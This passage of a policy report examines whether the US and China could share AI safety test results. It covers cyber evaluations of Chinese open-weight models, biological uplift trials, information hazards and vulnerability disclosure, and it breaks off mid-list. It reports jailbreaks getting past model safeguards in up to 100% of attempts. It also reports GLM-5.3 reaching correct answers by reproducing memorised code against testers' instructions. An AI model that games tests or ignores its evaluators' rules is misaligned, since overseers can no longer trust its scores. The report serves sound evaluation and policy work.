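The government released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* says that version 3.0 includes all the catastrophic risks that worry American legislators and many they don't discuss, such as threats to ideological security. Version 3.0 also counts supply chains cut off by other countries' export controls as a safety risk of AI itself. Talks on a joint list of risks could therefore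 bring up export controls, which MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to keep out of the dialogue.

### Does China have little to share?

American officials would be partly right to conclude from the SemiAnalysis count that China has little to offer in an exchange. But a lack of published results can mean either that nobody in China has measured a danger or that someone has and kept the findings private.

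CAICT probably has more results than it has published. Its benchmark has covered topics such as whether models make appeals for power, but a May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT has released some findings about misuse, including that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

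Companies may also hold private results, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. The Concordia newsletter reported in September that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October that Moonshot had curbed cyber offence by its Kimi models. It is plausible that the two companies were responding to internal test results, though they may have acted purely as a precaution. American testers would be much more interested in such results than in another public benchmark score.

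None of the Chinese testers described here appears to have published an uplift trial in biology, and they may not have run one. If no one in China has, someone there would have to run a trial before the results could be shared under an agreement with Washington.

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, says that the leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. The authorities focus mainly on information security and content control. Several people at the conference argued that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with less of it for testing. They may be right, but China also wants those limits lifted, and running a benchmark like Concordia's takes far less computing power than training a model.

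### Why the lack of a single counterpart matters

Most of the organisations in China that know how to test models do not have power over those models. Asia Society lists the CAC, the industry ministry, the Ministry of State Security, the police and the military among the bodies with a stake in AI policy. The American system is also fragmented, and a presidential order in June 2026 began to set up a separate, classified process for cyber testing. But foreign testers at least have a publicly known contact in the US government, CAISI, whose responsibilities are published.

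Without a Chinese equivalent, an American sender would struggle to know where a finding might end up. Concordia could discuss methods freely but couldn't promise that a ministry would act on a warning, and a ministry that could act might pass the details to Chinese security services. A Chinese researcher who wanted to share an unpublished result might also have to comply with Chinese secrecy law and satisfy several authorities, none of which is clearly responsible for approving it.

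China's Ministry of State Security already takes an interest in American models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes an article in which the ministry's head, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. An American agency would have to assume that any cyber finding it sent to a Chinese regulator might also interest the ministry.

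A standards group that first met on 31 March 2026 may be the closest thing China has to a single forum for AI testers. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a police research institute and a government centre that evaluates information security. At the meeting, Zhou suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. The group has no known authority to exchange findings with the US government, but its members could compare methods with CAISI and share what they learned with the bodies that run the tests.

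## How much do published tests of Chinese models already tell both sides?

American testers can test Chinese models without a Chinese partner. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI can download one, run it on its own servers and publish the results, which a developer in Beijing can read the same day. Findings therefore already reach both countries without an agreement, though most concern cyberattacks and hardly any concern biological weapons.

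### CAISI's reports since 2025

CAISI's first report on Chinese models, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models, including V3.1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST, the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

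Three months later CAISI reported on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model matched V3.1 on the Cybench hacking exercises and beat it on a second cyber benchmark, 50.5% to 36.7%. CAISI called Kimi only a modest improvement overall. The rest of the report covered the model's download numbers and how closely its answers followed Chinese Communist Party talking points, neither of which bears on misuse.

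In the next report, an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, which is the figure people quote most. This is an average over five subjects, including mathematics and natural science, and only one of the nine benchmarks concerned cyberattacks. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on that benchmark, a set of hard capture-the-flag exercises, from a sample of the tasks.

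Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. The report gives separate comparisons for cyber and overall ability. In cyber, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Overall, it was closer to an OpenAI model that was six months old, a difference that a single figure for the gap would have hidden.

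British testers reached a similar conclusion with their own tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to repair their systems with the best closed models before attackers get similar models without safeguards.

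| Chinese model | Report published | Cyber result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 40% on Cybench | GPT-5: 73.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 40% on Cybench | GPT-5: 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 32% on capture-the-flag exercises | GPT-5.5: 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 21.4% on ExploitBench | Claude Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Step 17 of 32 on a cyber range | Most cyber-capable models: step 28.5 on average |

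The percentages come from different benchmarks, so a lower number further down the table does not mean a weaker model.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out between the two dates. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

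The first was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it. It then has to write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning a program that takes advantage of the vulnerability. There are 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code up to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The score is the share of milestones the model reaches across all the tasks.

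Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Neither Chinese model achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. The milestones show that Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2, a difference that does not appear in the count of complete exploits.

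The second test was "The Last Ones", a cyber range that imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.3% to 45%.

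An attacker with ten attempts would have roughly a 3% chance of succeeding at least once at the bottom of that interval, a 65% chance if the true rate is 10%, and near certainty at the top. Attempts are also cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full-length run on the cyber range with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. In earlier tests, the best American model succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and another succeeded in six. The interval for six out of ten is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps with Kimi K3's. The average number of steps completed is a better basis for ranking the models because it reflects how far every attempt got.

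The range is easier than a real target. The attacker starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The designers also made sure the attack can be completed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once somebody directs it to and gives it access. That is narrower than saying it "can carry out cyberattacks", and a Chinese official who heard only the broader claim could reasonably dispute it.

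### How CAISI's scale works

CAISI combines many benchmarks into one number with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and chooses the values that best fit the pattern of successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, the chance that a model solves a task is:

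1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

Since 400 points multiply the odds by ten, 200 points multiply them by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. For a model with a 50% chance, 200 more points raise the odds from 1 to 1 to 3.16 to 1, which is a chance of 3.16/4.16, or about 76%. The same 200 points would raise a 10% chance only to about 26%, so points do not convert into a fixed number of percentage points.

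In its V4 Pro report, CAISI gave V4 Pro 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, these scores correspond to predicted success rates of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5. The eight-month lag comes from a separate comparison, in which V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before it.

This method allows comparisons between models that did not all take the same tests. It assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which may not hold if the model is good at moving through networks but poor at writing exploits. Kimi K3's cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than the other models'. CAISI fits the cyber scale separately from the overall one, so points on one chart are not comparable with points on the other.

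### What a Chinese developer can learn from the reports

A developer probably learns least from the public benchmarks, because it can run them itself. Private tests are more informative. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, not eight. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. No developer could have trained its model on those questions, so DeepSeek has reason to suspect that the benchmarks it chose overstate V4 Pro's ability.

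The Kimi K3 report also charts how many ExploitBench tasks each model reached each milestone on. Moonshot's engineers could use the chart to see where their model gets stuck, which would help them judge the danger but also train the model to attack better.

The reports contain information about American models that Chinese developers could not easily get. CAISI and UK AISI tested the closed American models with system-level safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, switched off, while paying customers get the models with the filters on. The GLM-5.2 report also includes scores for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public. A Chinese laboratory can learn from these scores roughly how capable the models are without the filters, though not how Anthropic produced that capability. The scores may still understate what the models can do, because the models had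 been trained to refuse harmful requests.

The Decoder offers distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, as an explanation for Kimi K3's results. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a model trained on the outputs they allow would be good at general tasks and weak at exploits, as Kimi K3 was. This explanation fits the scores, but so does the simpler one that Moonshot put less effort into cyber training.

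The published methods are detailed enough for another laboratory to repeat much of the work. The CAISI report on GLM-5.2 names the scaffold, the hardware and the model settings. CAISI allows 300 messages for each ExploitBench task and one million weighted tokens for the capture-the-flag exercises. Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and the weighting counts output tokens in full and input tokens for much less. The report describes CAISI's private set of 30 malicious cyber requests in general terms but does not print them.

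Of the layers of detail set out earlier, CAISI publishes everything down to the description of the method and withholds its private questions and the transcripts. It also reveals little about advanced elicitation, since it used a standard scaffold. UK AISI says it did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly. A Chinese tester would learn how the two institutes run a routine comparison, but not how much capability they could elicit from a model if they tried.

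Even so, the two July reports differ slightly. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points, and the joint test scored it at 24.4%. The joint report does not explain the difference. Three points hardly matter when the leading models score above 70%, but if a threshold had been set at 23%, GLM-5.2 would have been below it in CAISI's test and above it in the joint test.

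### The missing biology

The only direct result on biological misuse in the 2026 reports comes from the GLM-5.2 assessment. CAISI asked the model a private set of sensitive biological questions and measured how often it answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

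CAISI did not grade whether the answers were correct, so a model that gives detailed but wrong answers would score as badly as one that gives expert advice. The result shows that GLM-5.2's safeguards are weaker, but a Chinese official could not tell from it whether the model would help anyone make a weapon.

Several reports include general science tests, which can be mistaken for biological findings. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, only 1.5 points below Mythos Preview. But that score combines all three sciences, and answering exam questions is very different from rescuing a failed experiment. The reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and Kimi K3 include no biological misuse results, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its cyber comparison.

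For Chinese models, none of these reports contains an uplift study, a score on hands-on laboratory problems, or a judgment on whether a model crosses a biological threshold. CAISI and Chinese testers may hold private results, so the lack of published ones should not reassure a Chinese developer.

### Can Chinese readers trust an American test?

CAISI's work goes beyond safety. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate frontier Chinese models. CAISI's tasks also include assessing the state of international AI competition, the adoption of foreign AI systems and "malign foreign influence" through those systems. NIST describes CAISI as key to its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. When the first report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

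A Chinese reader has good reason to be suspicious of a test with that introduction. But the mandate seems to have affected the choice of subjects and the publicity more than the scores. CAISI has published results that favour Chinese developers, including that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that publicly available attacks never got GLM-5.2 to follow an outsider's malicious instructions while it worked for a user. CAISI also reproduced some of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own benchmark results to check that it was running their models properly.

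The choice of benchmarks is harder to defend, because no choice is neutral. CAISI says it committed to its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But the set could still have suited American models from the start. DeepSeek also chose the benchmarks in its own report, and an outsider can't say whether the true gap is two months or eight without deciding which abilities matter.

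Other testers' results for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, make it less likely that CAISI's tests are deliberately biased. CAISI estimated that the model was about four months behind leading American systems in cyber, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index and finds a longer lag. If CAISI were choosing tests to make Chinese models look weak, its estimate would probably show the longer lag of the two. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found that its ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

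Success rates can mislead for reasons unrelated to politics. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reached correct answers by repeatedly reproducing code from memory after testers had told it not to. A public benchmark built on known vulnerabilities could have the same problem. Irregular sensibly measured GLM-5.3's rule violations separately from its success in multistage attacks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

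A fairer complaint about the safeguard comparison is that CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary customers meet, and the Chinese models without any added filters. That comparison is right for someone who downloads GLM-5.2 and runs it at home, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's online service, which CAISI did not test and which could have extra protections.

Weak safeguards can also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate after guardrails stopped American models from helping. CAISI faults GLM-5.2 for never refusing to develop an exploit, but a defender may need the same help.

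China can't copy CAISI's approach with the strongest American models. Chinese testers can send requests to those that are on sale, as Concordia did with GPT 5.6 Sol, but they can't download the parameters or switch off the filters. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, says in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that outsiders can examine open-weight models more closely than closed ones. As a result, Americans get a thorough look at Chinese models, while Chinese readers get whatever results on American models CAISI includes for comparison. CAISI would lose much of its advantage if Chinese companies began to keep their best models closed.

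### What Chinese developers did afterwards

Chinese developers appear to have said little in public about CAISI's findings. Z.ai did not immediately respond when journalists asked about Irregular's tests. When asked about his own company's results on DeepSeek, Li said they showed problems common to all large models, not faults specific to one developer.

Z.ai's behaviour changed after the GLM-5.2 report. CAISI had noted that the company published no cyber or safeguard results of its own for that model. On 14 August, four weeks after the report, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with results on two cyber benchmarks, including ExploitBench. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners early access.

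The timing doesn't prove that CAISI caused any of this. Axios reports that Z.ai attributed the delay to the model's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The company had also faced warnings from elsewhere. Weeks before CAISI published, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described security researchers' concerns about GLM-5.2. Z.ai may simply have noticed that its new model was more dangerous.

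Z.ai's extra caution was also temporary, because its limits on access ended when it released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploits.

Later tests suggest that the safeguards did not improve much where CAISI had found them weakest. In July, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit development tasks. In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its offensive tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, a direct competitor of Z.ai, but Irregular's result also suggests that the safeguards are weak.

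Meanwhile the model's abilities grew quickly. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance. There is no evidence that CAISI's July scores prompted the training, and Z.ai may well have started it before the scores were published. But a public report that a model is behind on exploits can serve as a target for its developer as well as a warning.

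There is less evidence on the other two companies. In July, the joint test found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and by October Moonshot had curbed cyber offence by its Kimi models. Fangcun found that DeepSeek's version 4.1 was substantially safer than the company's earlier models. Either company could have been responding to foreign tests, Chinese regulators or customers, and neither seems to have said which.

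Z.ai has since become less open about the vulnerabilities its models find. It took down a list of them that it had published on a public website. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that the company now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases.

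## Which biological findings are dangerous to pass on?

A transcript that explains how to get past a difficult step in making a pathogen could be as useful in ten years as it is today. By contrast, when a model finds a vulnerability in a web browser, the browser's maker can write a patch, and a transcript of the attack is of little use to a criminal once most people have installed it. Biology has no equivalent to a patch. Vaccines and drugs can reduce the danger, but they usually take far longer to develop.

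A finding can also become more dangerous over time. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) points out that information becomes more hazardous if it depends on a technique that soon gets much cheaper. A finding that a tester judges safe to send this year may be dangerous in a few years, and the tester cannot take it back.

Some biological findings also expose a weakness in the model that developers can often fix, such as a prompt that gets past its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance allows testers to tell more people about it once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. Waiting makes sense for the prompt, but not for the dangerous answer it produced, which is still dangerous after the fix. With an open-weight model, the prompt also keeps working on copies people have already downloaded.

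### Bostrom's types of hazard

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts these dangers by the form in which the information travels:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without further detail. Sometimes it is enough to learn that a thing is possible.
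- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public. There are countless ways to do harm, and a warning can save an attacker much of the search for a good one.
- A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate.
- A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender.
- An evocation hazard comes from vivid wording that sets off a reaction that a dry account would not.

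Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effect. An enemy hazard makes an adversary stronger, and a competitiveness hazard strengthens a competitor who may mean no harm. Capability insight could be either, depending on whether the sender sees the recipient as a military adversary or a commercial rival.

Lewis and colleagues offer some rules for weighing these harms against the benefits of sharing in biology, which the typology doesn't try to do. They ask how much the information adds to what anyone can already find. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which one piece matters less while many others are missing, and the piece that is hardest to discover matters most. Information is also more dangerous if it can replace something an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment.

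The table applies these ideas to the invented biological test described earlier, with its 300 questions about general laboratory work.

| Layer | Does it name a route to harm? | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a threshold | No | Attention: it suggests that AI is worth trying |
| Aggregate score | No | Attention: it can show which model to choose |
| Score by category | No, but it may point towards one | Attention: it shows where the model is strongest |
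| Description of the method | No | Idea or data: others can copy the elicitation |
| Test questions and answers | Possibly | Data: limited here, because the questions are general |
| Full transcripts | Possibly | Data: good advice on the hardest problems |

Scores by category are the hardest to classify as safe or dangerous, because the risk depends so much on how narrow the categories are. "Fixing failed experiments" covers a large part of laboratory biology, so an attacker would learn almost nothing from a score for it. A category that named one step in making one pathogen would come close to revealing a route, even if only a percentage appeared beside it. The risk also depends on how difficult the task is. From a high score on the step where people usually fail, attackers would learn that the hardest part had become easier. A high score for reading the literature is less useful to them,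 because many could do that themselves.

There is some historical evidence for attention hazards. Lewis and colleagues describe how the Geneva agreement against biological weapons convinced Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and how American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. But an assessment of one more AI model would probably add little to this hazard, since AI companies and governments already publicly warn that models could help with biological weapons.

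### The largest public trial

Researchers have already published a good deal about uplift in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests and answers.

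The volunteers worked for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The trial provides no evidence of uplift and only weak evidence against it, because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

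They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they chose after seeing the data. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, about 14% could complete it with AI, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet-only group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

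The trial also shows that a model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how much it helps in practice. The models had done well on written biology tests, but both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. For one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see the models as less helpful, while participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

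These results are consistent with the position of the companies that, in 2025, could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help, because the trial could not rule that out either. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced systems could do. A Chinese tester who was told only "no significant difference" would miss nearly all of this.

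### Who sees the rest

Western developers and testers share more with each other than they publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* works on a common understanding of threat models, tests and safeguards, and common approaches to thresholds. The Forum also announced an information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, ten days after it published its three reporting tiers.

Under the tiers, a public report on a biological benchmark should include an example question with any hazardous detail, such as the name of a virus, removed. The report should not draw undue attention to a model that is both good at producing harmful information and poorly protected. Full threat models for the most severe dangers should mostly be withheld, even from trusted networks.

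The Frontier Model Forum puts private test sets in its most private tier, but adds in a footnote that testers may consider sharing their own with others through a trusted network. Lewis and colleagues suggested a similar approach in 2018, listing checks on who gets access to information as one option between full openness and full secrecy.

The guidance does not explain how an organisation qualifies for a trusted network or what happens if a member leaks information. Companies that already know each other may manage without such rules, but a Chinese tester who wanted to join would have no procedure to follow.

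The guidance recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks, but in practice researchers have been more open. Hong and colleagues published their detailed methods, including the pass mark for each task, and the results for each task. They did so after an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks and authorised publication. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board.

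The board's decision may have depended on the result, which the Forum's guidance allows. A trial in which AI barely helped gives an attacker little encouragement. If 40% of the AI group had succeeded, the board might well have withheld some of the same tables.

### Would a list of tasks help an attacker?

A list of the tasks models help with most contains no instructions, but some people would still keep it private because of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. An attacker who doesn't know where to begin could use the list to decide which parts of a project to give to a model and which to learn elsewhere. A more careful ranking of the tasks is more useful to both defenders and attackers. A list of the tasks models fail at has the same problem, since it shows where an attacker would need human help.

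The first argument for openness is that the tests are weak. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that the science of AI evaluation is still young and that developers sometimes test new models under severe time pressure. It argues that fuller public reports would let more experts spot mistakes and suggest better methods. Defenders also need to know which steps are becoming easier so they can decide what to watch for.

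Biologists have argued before about whether to withhold dangerous findings. In 2013, researchers reported a new type of toxin that the existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They left its genetic sequence out of their papers so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. This also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples and tested them, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

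The same thing could happen with a biological finding about AI. If CAISI told a Chinese tester that a model gave dangerously good advice, but would not explain how it had graded the answers, the tester could not discover an error in the grading. But sending samples to other laboratories was enough to expose the error about the toxin, so the case is a better argument for sharing with a few competent testers than for publishing everything.

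A longer dispute began in 2011 over experiments that made a dangerous animal virus more contagious. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the results, and the Dutch government tried to use export controls on the work in the Netherlands. Critics feared that the details would help someone build the virus. Supporters replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in nature. Lewis and colleagues consider the arguments on both sides largely unresolved. They also warn that a public dispute over whether to suppress a result draws the attention of the people it is meant to be kept from.

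Their most useful suggestion is to consider who the likely attackers are. A few highly skilled attackers probably know the easily discovered facts already, so sharing those facts helps defenders more than attackers. Even an easily discovered fact can be dangerous if there are many unskilled attackers, because most of them would never have found it. AI developers worry a great deal about novices, which is a reason to be cautious about what they publish. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the same facts from another government's specialists, as long as those specialists keep them private.

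By this standard, the task results in the trial look fairly safe to pass on. The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, a basic skill that more than half the internet group managed without it. A list showing that models had begun to solve the problems that nearly everyone in the trial failed to solve would be much more dangerous to share, but it would also be the list defenders most needed.

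### When the recipient is the Chinese government

A government can use information that would be worthless to a lone attacker, because it has laboratories, money and trained staff. Lewis and colleagues observe that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a would-be terrorist does. AI findings can also be hazardous in a terrorist's hands but not in a state's. A state that employs experienced virologists would gain little from learning how a model helps a beginner. It would gain more from a transcript in which a model helps experts with a problem they could not solve themselves. Some findings that American testers withhold from the public may therefore be safe to send to Beijing, but testers can't assume that a finding is safe to send because they trust American experts with it.

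American officials also have doubts about what China would do with biological knowledge. In its arms control compliance report, the US State Department (2025) says China has engaged in activities with possible uses in biological weapons, including research on toxins for potential military purposes. It says this "raises concerns" about China's compliance with Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or keeping biological agents and toxins without a peaceful justification.

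The report also assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the convention in 1984, so if this is right, the programme continued for several years after China promised to end it. The US State Department says it lacks the information to determine whether China has since eliminated the programme, as Article II of the convention requires.

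These are serious suspicions, but the report does not conclude that China is violating the treaty, as it concludes North Korea is. This leaves American officials some room to share biological findings with China, which would be much harder to defend if Washington had formally declared the country in violation.

China rejects the suspicions. In *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), its Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the country has always earnestly met its obligations. The ministry cites a criminal law against the illegal manufacture of pathogens, a 2021 biosecurity law and export controls on dual-use biological products. It also calls a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance and build trust, and regrets that earlier negotiations to strengthen the convention failed.

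The ministry does not accuse the United States in that document, but its remarks on verification raise a sensitive subject for Washington. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes more than two decades of American opposition to verification mechanisms for the convention. President Trump appeared to change course in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention and develop an AI verification system. The Washington Times (2025) reports that in the same speech he blamed the coronavirus pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas". The following month, Lentzos (2025) noted in *Statement on Biological Weapons* that the convention still had no formal way to verify compliance.

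Without a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, neither government can prove its case. Member countries have made a political commitment to report each year on matters such as their high-security laboratories and biological defence research, though not all do so regularly. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it has submitted a report every year since 1989. The US State Department agrees, but complains that the reports have never mentioned two suspected former weapons sites and leave out research on marine toxins. In an exchange of AI findings, too, each side could send something every year without the other being able to tell what was missing.

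The State Department thinks China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work related to biological weapons. If so, American testers protect little by withholding a score for a model that Chinese laboratories can already test. They have more to protect when a finding concerns a model that China can't get, or contains advice good enough to help an expert.

Scientists have agreed on general rules more easily than their governments have. In July 2021, Chinese and foreign researchers settled on the Tianjin Guidelines, a set of principles for codes of conduct in the life sciences. American and Chinese experts also discuss biosecurity in unofficial Track II meetings. But the guidelines cover how scientists should behave and don't specify who may see the results of a dangerous test.

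As with cyber findings, an American sender could not be sure who in China would see a biological warning. The foreign ministry is China's contact point for the convention. It coordinates the work with the health commission, which would need early warning of a new biological danger, and with the defence ministry. A warning meant for health officials could therefore reach the military, whose medical institutions are the focus of the State Department's concerns about China's recent toxin research.

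## Why do vulnerability rules make cyber findings hard to share?

A new software flaw is valuable to criminals and intelligence services until the software's maker patches it. Both governments have rules about who hears of such flaws first, and these rules limit what a tester can tell the other country.

### Known flaws and new ones

Most published cyber scores involve no new flaws. ExploitBench uses browser flaws that Google has already patched, and the designers of a cyber range plant the weaknesses themselves. A transcript from either test could still help someone attack a computer that hasn't been updated, but the testers have no software maker to notify.

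In a discovery test, the tester gives the model the current version of a real program and asks it to find flaws that nobody has reported. Each flaw it finds is a zero-day. Testers can also uncover zero-days by accident, because cyber ranges often run on real software and a model looking for the planted weakness may find an unreported flaw in that software instead.

Private researchers have already made such discoveries with AI. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* describes how a Californian security firm used an OpenAI model in August 2026 to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* covers a case closer to a US–China exchange. A small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that could have compromised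 millions of accounts on the Chinese app WeChat.

An aggregate finding such as "The model found 12 unknown flaws" wouldn't help anyone break into a computer, but the 12 technical reports behind it would. Adding only the product's name to the finding is also risky, because attackers would then know where to look.

### How coordinated disclosure works

A finder who wants a flaw repaired normally follows a procedure called coordinated disclosure:

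1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and works out which versions of the product have it.
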